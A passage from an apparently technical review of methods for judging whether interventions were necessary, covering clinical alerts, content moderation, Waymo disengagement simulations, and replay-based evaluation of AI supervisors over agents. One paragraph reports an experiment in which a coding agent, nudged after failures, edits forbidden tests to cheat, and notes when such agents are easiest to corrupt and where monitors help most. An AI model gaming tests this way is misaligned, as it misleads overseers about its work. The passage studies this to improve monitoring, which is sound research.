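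Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied software at Stanford Hospital that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At a score of 65, the system alerts the patient's nurse and doctor, who meet and go through a checklist. The researchers compared 963 patients whose highest scores were within 7 points of that threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert cut the risk of a rapid response team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

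The comparison assumes that staff cannot push a score across the threshold and that nothing else that matters changes abruptly there. The researchers found no pile-up of scores on either side of 65, and no jump in age or in other illnesses. They also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone. These patients' scores triggered no alerts, so there should have been no jump at 65, and the estimated jump of 2.7 points was compatible with zero.

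The result is still fragile because the interval is wide and includes zero when the comparison includes patients more than 9 points from the line. Staff also decide when to call the rapid response team or transfer a patient to intensive care, so some of the drop could have come from doctors feeling less need to call for help after already meeting about a patient, rather than from patients being healthier. Data on deaths could settle whether patients were healthier, but the estimate ranged from 6.4 points fewer deaths to 5.6 points more.

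Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used the same design on 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. The thresholds did not fully determine the outcome, because users could report a low-scoring comment and other systems could exempt a high-scoring one. Dividing the jump in outcomes at a threshold by the jump in the probability of intervention corrects for this. For example, if crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 10% to 60% and lowers later violations by 1 per 100 threads, then deletion prevents about 2 per 100.

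In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. Hiding a comment had no clear effect. The study measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so it did not count any violations the moderation systems missed.

A threshold comparison applies only to cases near the threshold. Stanford's figure can help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold to 62 or 68, but it gives little guidance about patients who score 90. For them, the alert might matter much more, or it might add nothing because the nurse already knows.

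### Weighting cases by the probability of intervention

If no experiment is possible and there is no sharp threshold, an analyst can try to correct the logs. For example, an agent might consider 1,000 risky actions and 1,000 safe ones, and stop 800 of the risky ones and 200 of the safe ones. Of the actions it lets through, 40 of the 200 risky ones and 16 of the 800 safe ones end in harm, so the raw harm rate is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%.

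| | Stopped | Let through | Harms among those let through | Stopped cases that each one stands for | Expected harms among the stopped cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | 800 | 200 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Safe actions | 200 | 800 | 16 | ¼ | 4 |

Each risky action that got through counts as four stopped actions, and each safe one counts as a quarter of one. With these weights, 16.4% of the stopped actions would have caused harm, about three times the raw rate.

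The correction is valid only if the log contains everything that influenced both the decision to stop and the risk of harm. If a user cancelled some actions after hearing a colleague mention an outage, those actions were riskier than they appear in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range instead of a single figure for cases where the decision-maker saw more than was recorded.

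Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every type of case had some chance of being stopped and some chance of going ahead. If the agent had stopped all 1,000 risky actions, there would be none that went ahead to give extra weight to. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the data omit no relevant factor. Overlap is missing when experts always decide a certain type of case the same way.

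Automated systems and people tend to fail different conditions. A company can record every input to a guardrail, but a guardrail with a fixed rule always treats the same input the same way, so there is no overlap between the cases it stops and the cases it allows. People are less consistent, which creates overlap, but they act on impressions that nobody writes down. Randomised withholding solves both problems because the company itself sets the probability of withholding.

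### From an average effect to necessary interventions

In a hypothetical experiment, harm follows 8% of the cases where the operator withheld the intervention and 3% of those where the operator allowed it, an average benefit of 5 percentage points. With 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error is about 2 points either way. With 100 in each, it is more than 6 points, so the operator could not rule out that the intervention does nothing. The discussion that follows treats both percentages as exact.

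It would be natural to conclude that 5% of the interventions prevented harm. In fact the figure could be as high as 8%, because some interventions may also have caused harm. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which the intervention prevents harm, $b$ the share in which it causes harm, and $c$ the share in which harm occurs either way. Without the intervention, harm occurs in the cases counted by $a$ and $c$. With it, harm occurs in the cases counted by $b$ and $c$. So

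$$a + c = 8\%, \qquad b + c = 3\%.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a - b = 5\%$, the average benefit, but two equations with three unknowns don't determine $c$. Neither $b$ nor $c$ can be negative, so $c$ must be between 0% and 3%. As $c$ rises from 0% to 3%, $a$ falls from 8% to 5% and $b$ from 3% to 0%.

| Harm either way ($c$) | Harm prevented ($a$) | Harm caused ($b$) | No harm either way |
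|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 3% | 89% |
| 1% | 7% | 2% | 90% |
| 3% | 5% | 0% | 92% |

All three rows would produce the same experimental results, so a larger experiment could not show which one is correct. Kallus proves that bounds of this type are the tightest that the data allow. The gap can be far larger than in this example. If half of a website's users click under the old design and half under the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half the users to start clicking and the other half to stop.

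The bounds narrow to a single value if the operator assumes that an intervention never causes harm, which statisticians call monotonicity. Then $b$ is zero, $c$ must be 3%, and exactly 5% of the interventions prevented harm. The assumption may be reasonable for a pause before an agent has begun its work, but it is risky for an emergency stop on a motorway. Even a message on a doctor's screen may violate it. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report on kidney-injury alerts, cites a 2021 trial in which alerts were associated with higher death rates at non-teaching hospitals. That subgroup result could be due to chance, and Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found no link between such alerts and lower mortality across 13 studies. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that an alert is harmless.

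Recording more about each case can narrow the bounds without that assumption. Suppose that half of the pauses come before a coding agent starts a job and half come in the middle of a database migration. Before a job, 15% of cases lead to harm without the pause and 1% with it. During a migration, 1% lead to harm without the pause and 5% with it, because a half-finished migration corrupts data. The average rates of harm are still 8% without the pause and 3% with it.

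| | Harm without the pause | Harm with it | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a job | 15% | 1% | 14–15% | 0–1% |
| During a migration | 1% | 5% | 0–1% | 4–5% |
| All cases | 8% | 3% | 7–8% | 2–3% |

An operator who had assumed that pauses never cause harm would have reported that 5% of them prevented it, a figure now below the lowest possible value. The operator also learns to stop pausing during migrations, which is more useful. *Causes of Effects* (2021) notes that bounds normally narrow within groups of similar cases, and shows that knowing how the variables influence one another can narrow them further.

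### What the experiment implies for a single event

The same figures give a probability of necessity for each type of entry in the experiment's log. For example, no harm followed in 97% of the treated cases, and the intervention would prevent harm in 5% to 8% of all cases. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a probability of necessity of 5.2% to 8.2% for treated cases without harm.

| What the log shows | Question | Range | If interventions never cause harm |
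|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, no harm | Was it necessary? | 5.2–8.2% | 5.2% |
| Intervention, harm | Did it cause the harm? | 0–100% | 0% |
| No intervention, harm | Would it have prevented the harm? | 62.5–100% | 62.5% |
| No intervention, no harm | Would it have caused harm? | 0–3.3% | 0% |

The operator can be fairly confident that more than nine in ten of the uneventful interventions prevented nothing. When the operator withheld the intervention and harm followed, the intervention would more likely than not have prevented it. But when harm follows an intervention, the experiment doesn't narrow down at all how likely it is that the intervention caused it. People most want these incidents explained, and each one has to be investigated individually.

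Courts face a similar question when someone blames an illness on an exposure. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk. If nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability that the exposure was necessary for the illness is at least $1 - 1/RR$, where $RR$ is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. This probability is therefore above 50% whenever the exposure more than doubles the risk. With the missing intervention as the exposure, $RR$ is 8/3 and the formula gives the 62.5% in the table.

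These probabilities describe groups, so they don't show which type of event a single log entry records. The operator can still decide whether to keep the intervention, because that decision depends mainly on its average benefit and its drawbacks. Operators can therefore use an experiment to evaluate a policy without classifying any individual intervention as a success or a failure. The probabilities apply only to cases like those in the experiment. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* examines how many cases are needed to estimate them.

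### Randomising interventions during an agent's run

Someone could step in at many points during an agent's run, and stepping in at one point changes what happens at later ones. Sawarni and colleagues designed an experiment for this, based on trials of health apps that send people prompts at random moments. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, their software paused the call and gave it a separate 50% chance of being reviewed by another AI model. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Calls that weren't selected for review went ahead.

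The effect of a review depends on what happens at later calls, so the researchers estimate three different effects.

| Effect | Treatment of later calls |
|---|---|
| Reviewing this call, compared with not reviewing it | A coin toss decides each later review |
| Reviewing this call, compared with not reviewing it | No later reviews |
| Reviewing every call of one type, compared with never reviewing | The chosen rule applies throughout the run |

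The effect of a review when coin tosses still decide the later ones is the easiest to estimate. A statistical model uses the run so far to predict the chance of success with and without a review. The estimate starts with the difference between these predictions, then corrects it using the error in the prediction for the option the coin selected, divided by that option's probability. Suppose the model predicts 60% with a review and 50% without, a fair coin selects a review, and the run succeeds. The score for that call is $0.1 + (1 - 0.6)/0.5 = 0.9$. If the run had failed, the score would have been −1.1. A single score doesn't show whether that review helped, but the average over many calls is correct even if the model predicts badly, because the researchers know the odds of the coin.

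The other two effects are harder to estimate because few runs follow the required pattern. If ten more calls remain, only about one run in 1,000 will have no further reviews. The researchers therefore estimate how much each later review contributed and adjust the final result for it. This uses every run, but it depends on choosing the right formula for how a review's effect varies with the situation.

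They tested the adjustment on τ-bench Retail, a simulated shop where an agent handles customers' orders and accounts. They used 2,280 randomised runs to predict the gain from each of nine review rules, such as reviewing every request for order details, and then ran each rule 456 times. The predicted and measured gains were positive for all nine rules, and the measured gain fell within the predicted range for eight.

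How much a review helped depended heavily on the type of call. In the shop, reviews helped the small model GPT-5 nano when it cancelled orders or changed the items in them, but had no clear effect when it changed payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data made almost no difference on average, although reviewing look-ups of account details did help. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation tools raised the task score by 1.8 points, but the interval included zero. For the tool that builds a timestamp from a date, the gain was 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

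The researchers also used the design to find out when an agent is easiest to corrupt. In ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems, some tests contradict each other and the rules forbid the agent to edit them. After each failed attempt, a coin toss decided whether the agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, received a neutral note or one encouraging it to cheat. The note encouraging cheating raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. It had almost no effect when fewer than half of the tests passed, but added 5.7 points when at least 80% did. A monitor with limited capacity might therefore be best used on agents that pass most of the tests and have few attempts left.

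Some of the findings for individual tools are probably due to chance. The ToolSandbox analysis covers 49 overlapping groups of calls, and with 95% intervals, one would expect two or three to show an effect even if reviews did nothing. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat the results as leads for separate trials with comparisons fixed in advance. The agents were also small models on fairly easy benchmarks. Finally, the estimates measure the value of sending a call to review, not the value of the reviewer's corrections. Approved calls go ahead as they would have without review, which dilutes the estimates.

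The experiment required permission to leave half of the calls unreviewed, but it did not require replay, which obtains the missing outcome by restoring a saved state and trying the other action. Leaving calls unreviewed does no harm when the customers are simulated, but in a real shop some of those calls would cancel real orders. An operator could start by randomising reviews of calls that only read data, because mistakes there are easier to undo and, for GPT-5 nano at least, reviewing those calls made a difference.

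## Reconstructing the missing outcome by simulation and replay

Some interventions are too dangerous to withhold at random, and experiments measure average effects, while investigators often want to know about one event. The alternative is to reconstruct the situation just before the intervention and let it continue without one. Engineers have to simulate this for a car because they can't restore the street to its earlier state, but for a software agent they can sometimes restore the situation exactly from a saved state and replay it.

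### Waymo's simulations of disengagements

In 2019 the robotaxi company Waymo tested its automated cars around Phoenix, Arizona, mostly with trained operators behind the wheel who could take over at any time. When an operator took over, the company could not see what its software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimated this.

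The engineers gave the software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the disengagement, along with the sensor data from the road, and had it drive a simulated car for a few seconds. They used the version that had been on the car that day, because later versions had learned from these same disengagements and could have made the 2019 record look better than it was.

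Next they checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap did not prove that a collision would have happened, because the people in the recording were reacting to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so they take over and resume the original speed, and the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation the software keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

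For each overlap, the engineers therefore replaced the recorded path with a model of how a person would have reacted. In this model, people respond when traffic violates their expectations, for example when the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. After a delay, they brake or swerve within human limits. Waymo fitted the model to data from real crashes and near-crashes, with separate versions for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. If the simulation still ended in a collision, the engineers estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact.

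Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. In four of the simulated contacts, another car tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn. The operator took over, but in the simulation without the takeover, the software turned and the cars collided. These takeovers are good candidates for necessary interventions. In two other cases there was a collision despite the takeover, but the simulation without it produced a worse one, so Waymo counted the simulated collision. Those takeovers probably reduced harm without preventing it. Five of the 29 simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag, and Waymo expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe injuries.

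More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so the 29 contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements. Only a tiny fraction of these had anything to do with safety, so the result does not mean that the operators were overcautious 999 times in 1,000. Judging their caution would require dividing the number of contacts by the number of safety-related takeovers alone.

### How much depends on the other driver

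In one simulated collision, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane late at night. The simulated Waymo vehicle braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour because the engineers assumed that a driver behaving this way was too impaired or tired to react. That assumption is sensible, but if the driver had swerved, there might have been no collision.

Waymo's model also gave a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Suppose 10% of the drivers behind a braking car are looking at their phones. A model of an attentive driver always brakes in time, so it would predict no collisions in 100 such cases, when about ten would occur on the road. A model of a slow driver would predict too many collisions. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error, describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive", and suggest that later work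 could give each outcome a probability.

Another asymmetry, which the engineers do not discuss, is that they applied the driver model only to disengagements with an overlap. The model could therefore remove a contact from the count but could rarely add one. If a driver would have swerved to avoid the slowing Waymo car and hit a cyclist, the simulation would miss that collision unless the recorded paths crossed. The simulations also stopped at the first impact, but this omission matters less because, in police-reported data from similar roads, 99% of collisions that began between two vehicles had no worse impact afterwards.

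The driver models belonged to Waymo, so outsiders could not rerun the simulations with different assumptions. Claims about what a car would have done are hard to settle when only one side has the software. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports on a San Francisco father whose two-year-old daughter fell in a crosswalk. He said a Waymo car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet of her. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. The father could not have tested that claim himself, even with a video of the whole event.

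### Newer models of drivers and streets

Waymo has since developed its driver models into benchmarks. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced the driver who had to respond to the danger, once with Waymo's software and once with a model of an unimpaired human who never looks away. In the 16 conflicts analysed, the software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model human 84%. These simulations compare the car with a very good driver, rather than with the car left alone as in the disengagement simulations. In June, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to the human model, developed with the Delft University of Technology, which it also uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

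In February, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces the camera images and laser-scanner readings a car would have received on a route it never drove. The company lists, as one use, testing whether a car could safely have driven on when it yielded instead. An operator would ask the same question about a stop that may have been needless, and the older simulation method could answer it only while the simulated route stayed close to the recorded one.

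A generative model can simulate a different situation from the one the AI system faced. Suppose a car pulls out of a particular side street in 5 of every 100 approaches, and an automated car brakes for it on one of those occasions. An engineer gives a generative model the seconds before the car appeared and uses it to simulate what would have happened without braking. In about 95 of 100 runs, no car will pull out, so the braking will look unnecessary even though the recording shows that a car did pull out.

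Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, state the error formally. Let $H$ be the recording up to the decision, $F$ the recording after it, and $a'$ the alternative action. The models predict the video $Y$ from

$$p(Y \mid H, a'), \quad \text{but the counterfactual outcome requires} \quad p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F).$$

The second expression uses what happened afterwards to infer what kind of situation this was before changing the action. Waymo's 2020 method did this in a simple way, by keeping the sensor data and other road users' paths as recorded.

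To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene more than once. In each of 186 cases, they recorded the original action, the alternative, and the alternative again without the event, such as a car pulling out. They scored a model's prediction from 0, if it matched the video without the event, to 1, if it matched the video with it. Two publicly available models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, so their predictions were closer to the video without the event. When the researchers copied the later recording into the new camera view and let the models fill in the rest, the scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70.

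The test did not include Waymo's model, and it covered only one second of driving in which other road users followed a script, so it does not show how people would have reacted. *DRARL* (2025), which presents a method for improving automated cars using their disengagements, addresses that problem for developers. It warns that a system trained among recorded road users who cannot react to it will fit itself to one set of movements and may become more dangerous.

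Companies mostly judge the realism of their own simulators. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7%, based on how closely its system drives in simulation to how it drives on the road. But fewer than one in 1,000 of Waymo's disengagements led to a simulated contact, so a simulator could match nearly all driving and still be wrong about most of the moments that determine whether an intervention was necessary.

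### Replaying a software agent from a saved state

Even a simulator may not restore a scene exactly. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of alternative driving manoeuvres, recreates each situation by rerunning the route with the same settings and random seed. It cautions that this does not restore the exact state. A software agent's situation in a closed environment is easier to restore because it consists entirely of data.

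*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark from October, uses this method to test whether one AI model can correct another's mistakes. The agent under study, called the worker, looks up orders and policies, issues refunds, cancels purchases and sends emails for a simulated online shop. When it finishes, a program compares the shop's records with the correct result, down to the cent.

Suppose a run has failed. A second model picks one step and proposes a different action for it. The software repeats every earlier action from the start and checks that each response matches the original byte for byte. It then carries out the new action, shows the worker the result and lets the worker continue alone. Because a language model may choose differently each time, the software runs the continuation five times.

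Success in those runs does not yet show that the new action helped, since the worker might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The software therefore also performs a placebo replay. It restores the same state, repeats the worker's original action and again lets the worker continue five times. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score for replacing the original action $a$ with $a'$ at step $t$ is

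$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') \;-\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a).$$

If four of the five continuations succeed with the new action and one of five succeeds with the old action, the score is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, or 60 points. This is still weak evidence about a single event. If the new action made no difference and five of the ten runs succeeded by luck, a split at least this favourable to the new action would occur about one time in ten.

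Without the placebo, a model could earn credit for doing nothing. When Canale and Soulis chose steps at random and repeated the worker's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The placebo must also start from the same step as the model's change. In one of their cases, a worker calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries and then sent an email that lacked required information. Seven of the 13 models they tested replaced the email at step 43 and scored 80 points, because all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five in the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the placebo. The placebo did better from step 42 because the worker wrote a new email, whereas the placebo from step 43 sent the faulty one again.

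Canale and Soulis kept only runs with a stable outcome. They restarted each candidate run five times from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. They kept a failed run if at most one restart succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did. They kept 62 of 78 failures but only 41 of 65 successes, so more than a third of the successful runs did not reliably succeed again.

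This screening makes the benchmark more precise, but it removes many of the cases that an operator would find hardest to judge. If a run succeeds in three out of five restarts, it is unclear whether an intervention was needed. Such cases may be the norm for better agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect stable failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which made 210 attempts at 70 tasks. It failed consistently on only three tasks, and even those runs succeeded at least 60% of the time when replayed.

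### Intervening while the agent works

In a second test, the supervising model watches a run as it unfolds without knowing how it will end. Before each irreversible action it can let the worker proceed or replace the action with another, and it may do this only once per run. The recorded runs had no supervisor, so the placebo replay estimates the counterfactual outcome directly, as what the worker would have achieved if the supervisor had let it carry on. (For a stop in a real log the roles are reversed. The original action is the stop, and the investigator has to replay the action it blocked.)

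Each supervisor watched the 62 stable failures and 25 of the stable successes. Every intervention lowered the supervisor's score by 5 points, whether or not it helped, to account for the disruption of interrupting.

| Supervisor | Failing runs with an intervention | Gain in success on failing runs | False alarms on succeeding runs | Net score per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
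| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors were good at telling which runs were in trouble. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 65 interventions, 62 were on runs heading for failure, so an auditor who checked only whether the trigger was valid would give it 95%. But those interventions raised the success rate by only 31 points, so most of them did not rescue the run. Replay measures whether a supervisor fixed the problem as well as recognised it, which a record of correct and false alarms does not.

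The false alarms did little harm beyond the 5-point penalty, because the supervisor had usually issued a refund or sent an email in the worker's place. The worker then completed the task as before. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, but the ranking stayed the same when Canale and Soulis set it to 0, 10 or 20.

The share of runs that would fail matters more than the size of the charge. In the test, 71% of runs were heading for failure, but few companies would deploy an agent that fails so often. Suppose that only 5% of runs would fail, that the rates in the table still hold, and that false alarms have no effect beyond the charge. In 1,000 runs, GPT-6 Luna would intervene on all 50 failing runs and gain 1,645 points. It would also raise about 304 false alarms, and its interventions would incur a total charge of 1,770 points, for a net loss of about 125. Claude Haiku 5.5, only two points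 ahead of it in the table, would gain about 1,340 points after the charge. These false alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only 25 succeeding runs.

The supervisors might also have recognised a worker by its style, since 18 of the 25 successes came from Qwen 3.8 Flash and none of the failures did. To check this, Canale and Soulis gave four of the supervisors six more successes from the weaker workers. If the supervisors had simply distrusted weaker workers, they would have raised more false alarms on those workers' successes than on Qwen's, but they raised fewer (8% compared with 18%).

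### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Four of the supervisors also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards, when they could read the whole run and knew it had failed. For three of them, the live and after-the-fact scores did not differ detectably. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 45.2 points afterwards and 30.6 live, a gap of 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23).

The rules of the live test probably do not explain the gap. A live supervisor can act only before an irreversible action, but Sol named such a moment in 90% of its diagnoses anyway, and those diagnoses scored 48.2 points. The gap seems to come from how Sol intervened. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, Sol made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order, while the other supervisors did so in 41% to 48%. Sol also tended to act early. A worker that has just read the right policy can still issue the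 wrong refund twenty steps later, so correcting the refund itself is more reliable.

One model out of four is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason to be careful with incident reviews that conclude a monitor "should have caught" a mistake. The reviewer can see the whole run and knows it went wrong, and GPT-6.1 Sol did considerably worse without that information.

Replay tests whether changing a step would change the result, which is narrower than finding the cause of a failure, as many reviews try to do. If a worker skipped the policy at step 5 and issued a wrong refund at step 40, making it read the policy and correcting the refund may each lead to success. Both corrections would then score high, although a reviewer looking for the cause would probably name only step 5. This is an advantage when judging an intervention, because an operator wants to know whether the intervention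 changed the result, and it can do so even at a point where nothing had yet gone wrong.

### Trying every alternative

ReplayRCA compares one proposed action with the original. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, published the same month, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared every kind of action available at each decision. They used ToolSandbox, the simulated phone, and sorted the agent's possible actions into four kinds: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change, or make an irreversible one. At 1,036 decision points they copied the state, forced the agent to take each permitted kind of action for one turn, and let it finish alone. This gave 3,115 outcomes. They gave each outcome 1 point for success, then subtracted a penalty for the interactions and 1 point for a critical error, meaning an irreversible action without the required authorisation.

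The dataset contains what a normal log lacks, namely the result of asking and of not asking in the same situation. But Liu and colleagues ran each alternative only once, and they show how this can mislead. Suppose that asking the user costs 0.1 points, and that in 11% of cases it avoids a failure that would cost 1 point. Asking then gains 0.9 points 11% of the time and loses 0.1 points 89% of the time. On average it gains

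$$0.11 \times 0.9 - 0.89 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

so asking is slightly better. Yet in 89% of single comparisons it looks worse.

Averaging thousands of such comparisons would correct the error. But Liu and colleagues trained a model partly to rank the alternatives, with a method that penalises it whenever it fails to put the observed winner far enough ahead. When the model is undecided, a small observed difference changes it as much as a large one. The 89 small losses therefore outweigh the 11 large gains, and this method would train a model not to ask, even with unlimited data.

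In this example, a wrong choice loses only 0.01 points on average. The error becomes serious when the failure is rarer and much larger, as with the hundred stops at a 3% risk. All of those stops were correct, although about 97 of them prevented nothing. A single replay is therefore most likely to give the wrong verdict on interventions that guard against disasters.

Chance had a large effect on the actual data. The researchers repeated the procedure three times with different random seeds, while the agent always chose its most likely next word. The best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points (48%), but the kind of action that was best on average stayed the same in all three rounds. As with experiments, the verdict on the policy was much more stable than the verdict on a single event.

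### Why constant intervention lowered performance

Liu and colleagues used the outcomes to train SURE-Act, a controller that chooses the kind of action and leaves the agent to carry it out. When the controller decided at every step, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the average task score fell by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then added a rule that permanently returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose to 0.03 above that of the agent alone.

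The training data partly explain the fall. Each outcome measured the value of one intervention after which the agent worked freely, so the measured values don't apply to a controller that intervenes at every step. The same limit applies to any replay. Finding that a single pause would have prevented a failure doesn't show that twenty pauses would have been better, or even that the one pause would have helped an agent already stopped nineteen times.

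The improvement is uncertain. On types of task that the controller never saw, the same agent gained 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.07. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, but always with the same kind of action, also did slightly better than the agent alone, and two direct comparisons did not show that the trained controller beat the schedule. Much of the benefit may therefore come from intervening less. Critical errors rose in every evaluation of the improved version that reported them, so the controller did not make the agent safer.

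### When replay fails

A restoration is exact only if the copy contains everything relevant. For the table "customers_old", an engineer could restore a copy of the database from just before the agent's question, delete the table and run the invoicing program. If the program fails, the pause very probably saved the billing records. If nothing fails, the engineer learns only that nothing in the copy needed the table. A customer's own software might have read it over the internet, and the engineer cannot return that customer's computer to its earlier state. Nor can the engineer do this for a bank that has received a payment or a person who has read an email. A replay must leave these out or simulate them, and it must block real side effects, such as sending the email again.

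The agent itself may be one of these outside systems. Many companies rent a language model from a supplier, who may change or withdraw it, so a replay six months later may test a different agent. Canale and Soulis note this risk and point out that an investigator can keep a model unchanged only if its weights are published.

People are harder to restore than software. In the simulated shop nobody answers the worker's questions, and on the simulated phone a program plays the user. In a real session, the user who said no to deleting the table might have noticed the deletion and reversed it within a minute if the agent had gone ahead, or might have begun to approve everything after three more questions. A recorded answer is also of no use once the replayed agent asks a different question. A model of the user can supply the missing responses, but the result then depends on that model, as Waymo's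 result depended on its model of the driver behind.

Some consequences appear only after the replay has ended. Waymo simulated only a few seconds. A deleted table might not matter until the accountants need it at the end of the year. The longer a replay runs, the more its result depends on what the system does after the action being judged. In *BranchDrive*, a separate driving program takes over after each manoeuvre, so any longer-term result would partly measure how well that program recovers.

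Stopping a replay early can also distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues also built a dataset from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, and cut each replay off after a fixed number of turns. The benchmark's scoring program gives zero to any conversation that has not ended naturally. Handing the customer over to a person ends the conversation at once, so it was the only choice that could score above zero. Controllers trained on these results chose to hand over at all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues traced the pattern to their cut-off and withdrew any conclusion about the controller. A company that evaluated its agent's escalations this way could easily conclude that the agent should always escalate.

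An operator can test a replay system on cases where the real outcome is known. If the operator already withholds some low-risk actions at random, it can save the state before each action, replay the ones that went ahead, and compare the replayed outcomes with the real ones. If, for example, 21% of those actions ended in harm but only 7% of the replays did, the replay system is missing about two thirds of the harm, and a replay suggesting that a particular stop was needless is weak evidence.

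## Near misses and the evidence from emergency braking

Few operators can replay or simulate every intervention, so many rely on near misses, events that came close to harm without causing it. Near misses are much more common than accidents, and they seem to give some indication of what would have happened without the intervention. How much they reveal depends on what stopped the harm and on how the operator measures "close".

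A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a coding agent having permission to delete a live billing table that has no backup. If the agent issues the delete command and a typo in the table's name makes it fail, that is a near miss. If the command works, it is an incident, at least in the narrow sense of an event that did harm. Many organisations count near misses as incidents too. A false alarm is an intervention with an invalid trigger, such as when a guardrail misclassifies a harmless query as a deletion and blocks it.

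Definitions of a near miss differ on whether luck must play a part. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reserves the term for events in which chance helped to avert failure. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity also includes events that were successfully prevented. If a car's emergency brake stops it a metre from a child, as the engineers intended, the event is a near miss under the directive's definition but arguably not under the narrower one. Two companies with identical records could therefore report very different numbers of near misses.

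### Two readings of one close call

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. By the usual account, three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb no longer protected it, and a single switch prevented an explosion. One can say that the safeguards worked, since the designers had included several in case some failed, or that the system nearly failed. Safety theorists have read the wider record of nuclear close calls both as proof of robust design and as proof of good luck, and more close calls of the same kind won't settle the argument.

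More detail about each event can help, starting with how much margin was left, in metres, seconds or whatever unit suits the danger. A car that stops 10 metres short could have coped with a wetter road, unlike one that stops 10 centimetres short.

It also matters whether the same safeguard or accident would prevent harm again. A permission rule that rejects a delete command will keep rejecting it, but a typing error in the command protects the table only once. Investigators can test this by asking whether harm would still have been avoided if small details, such as the spelling of the table's name, had been different.

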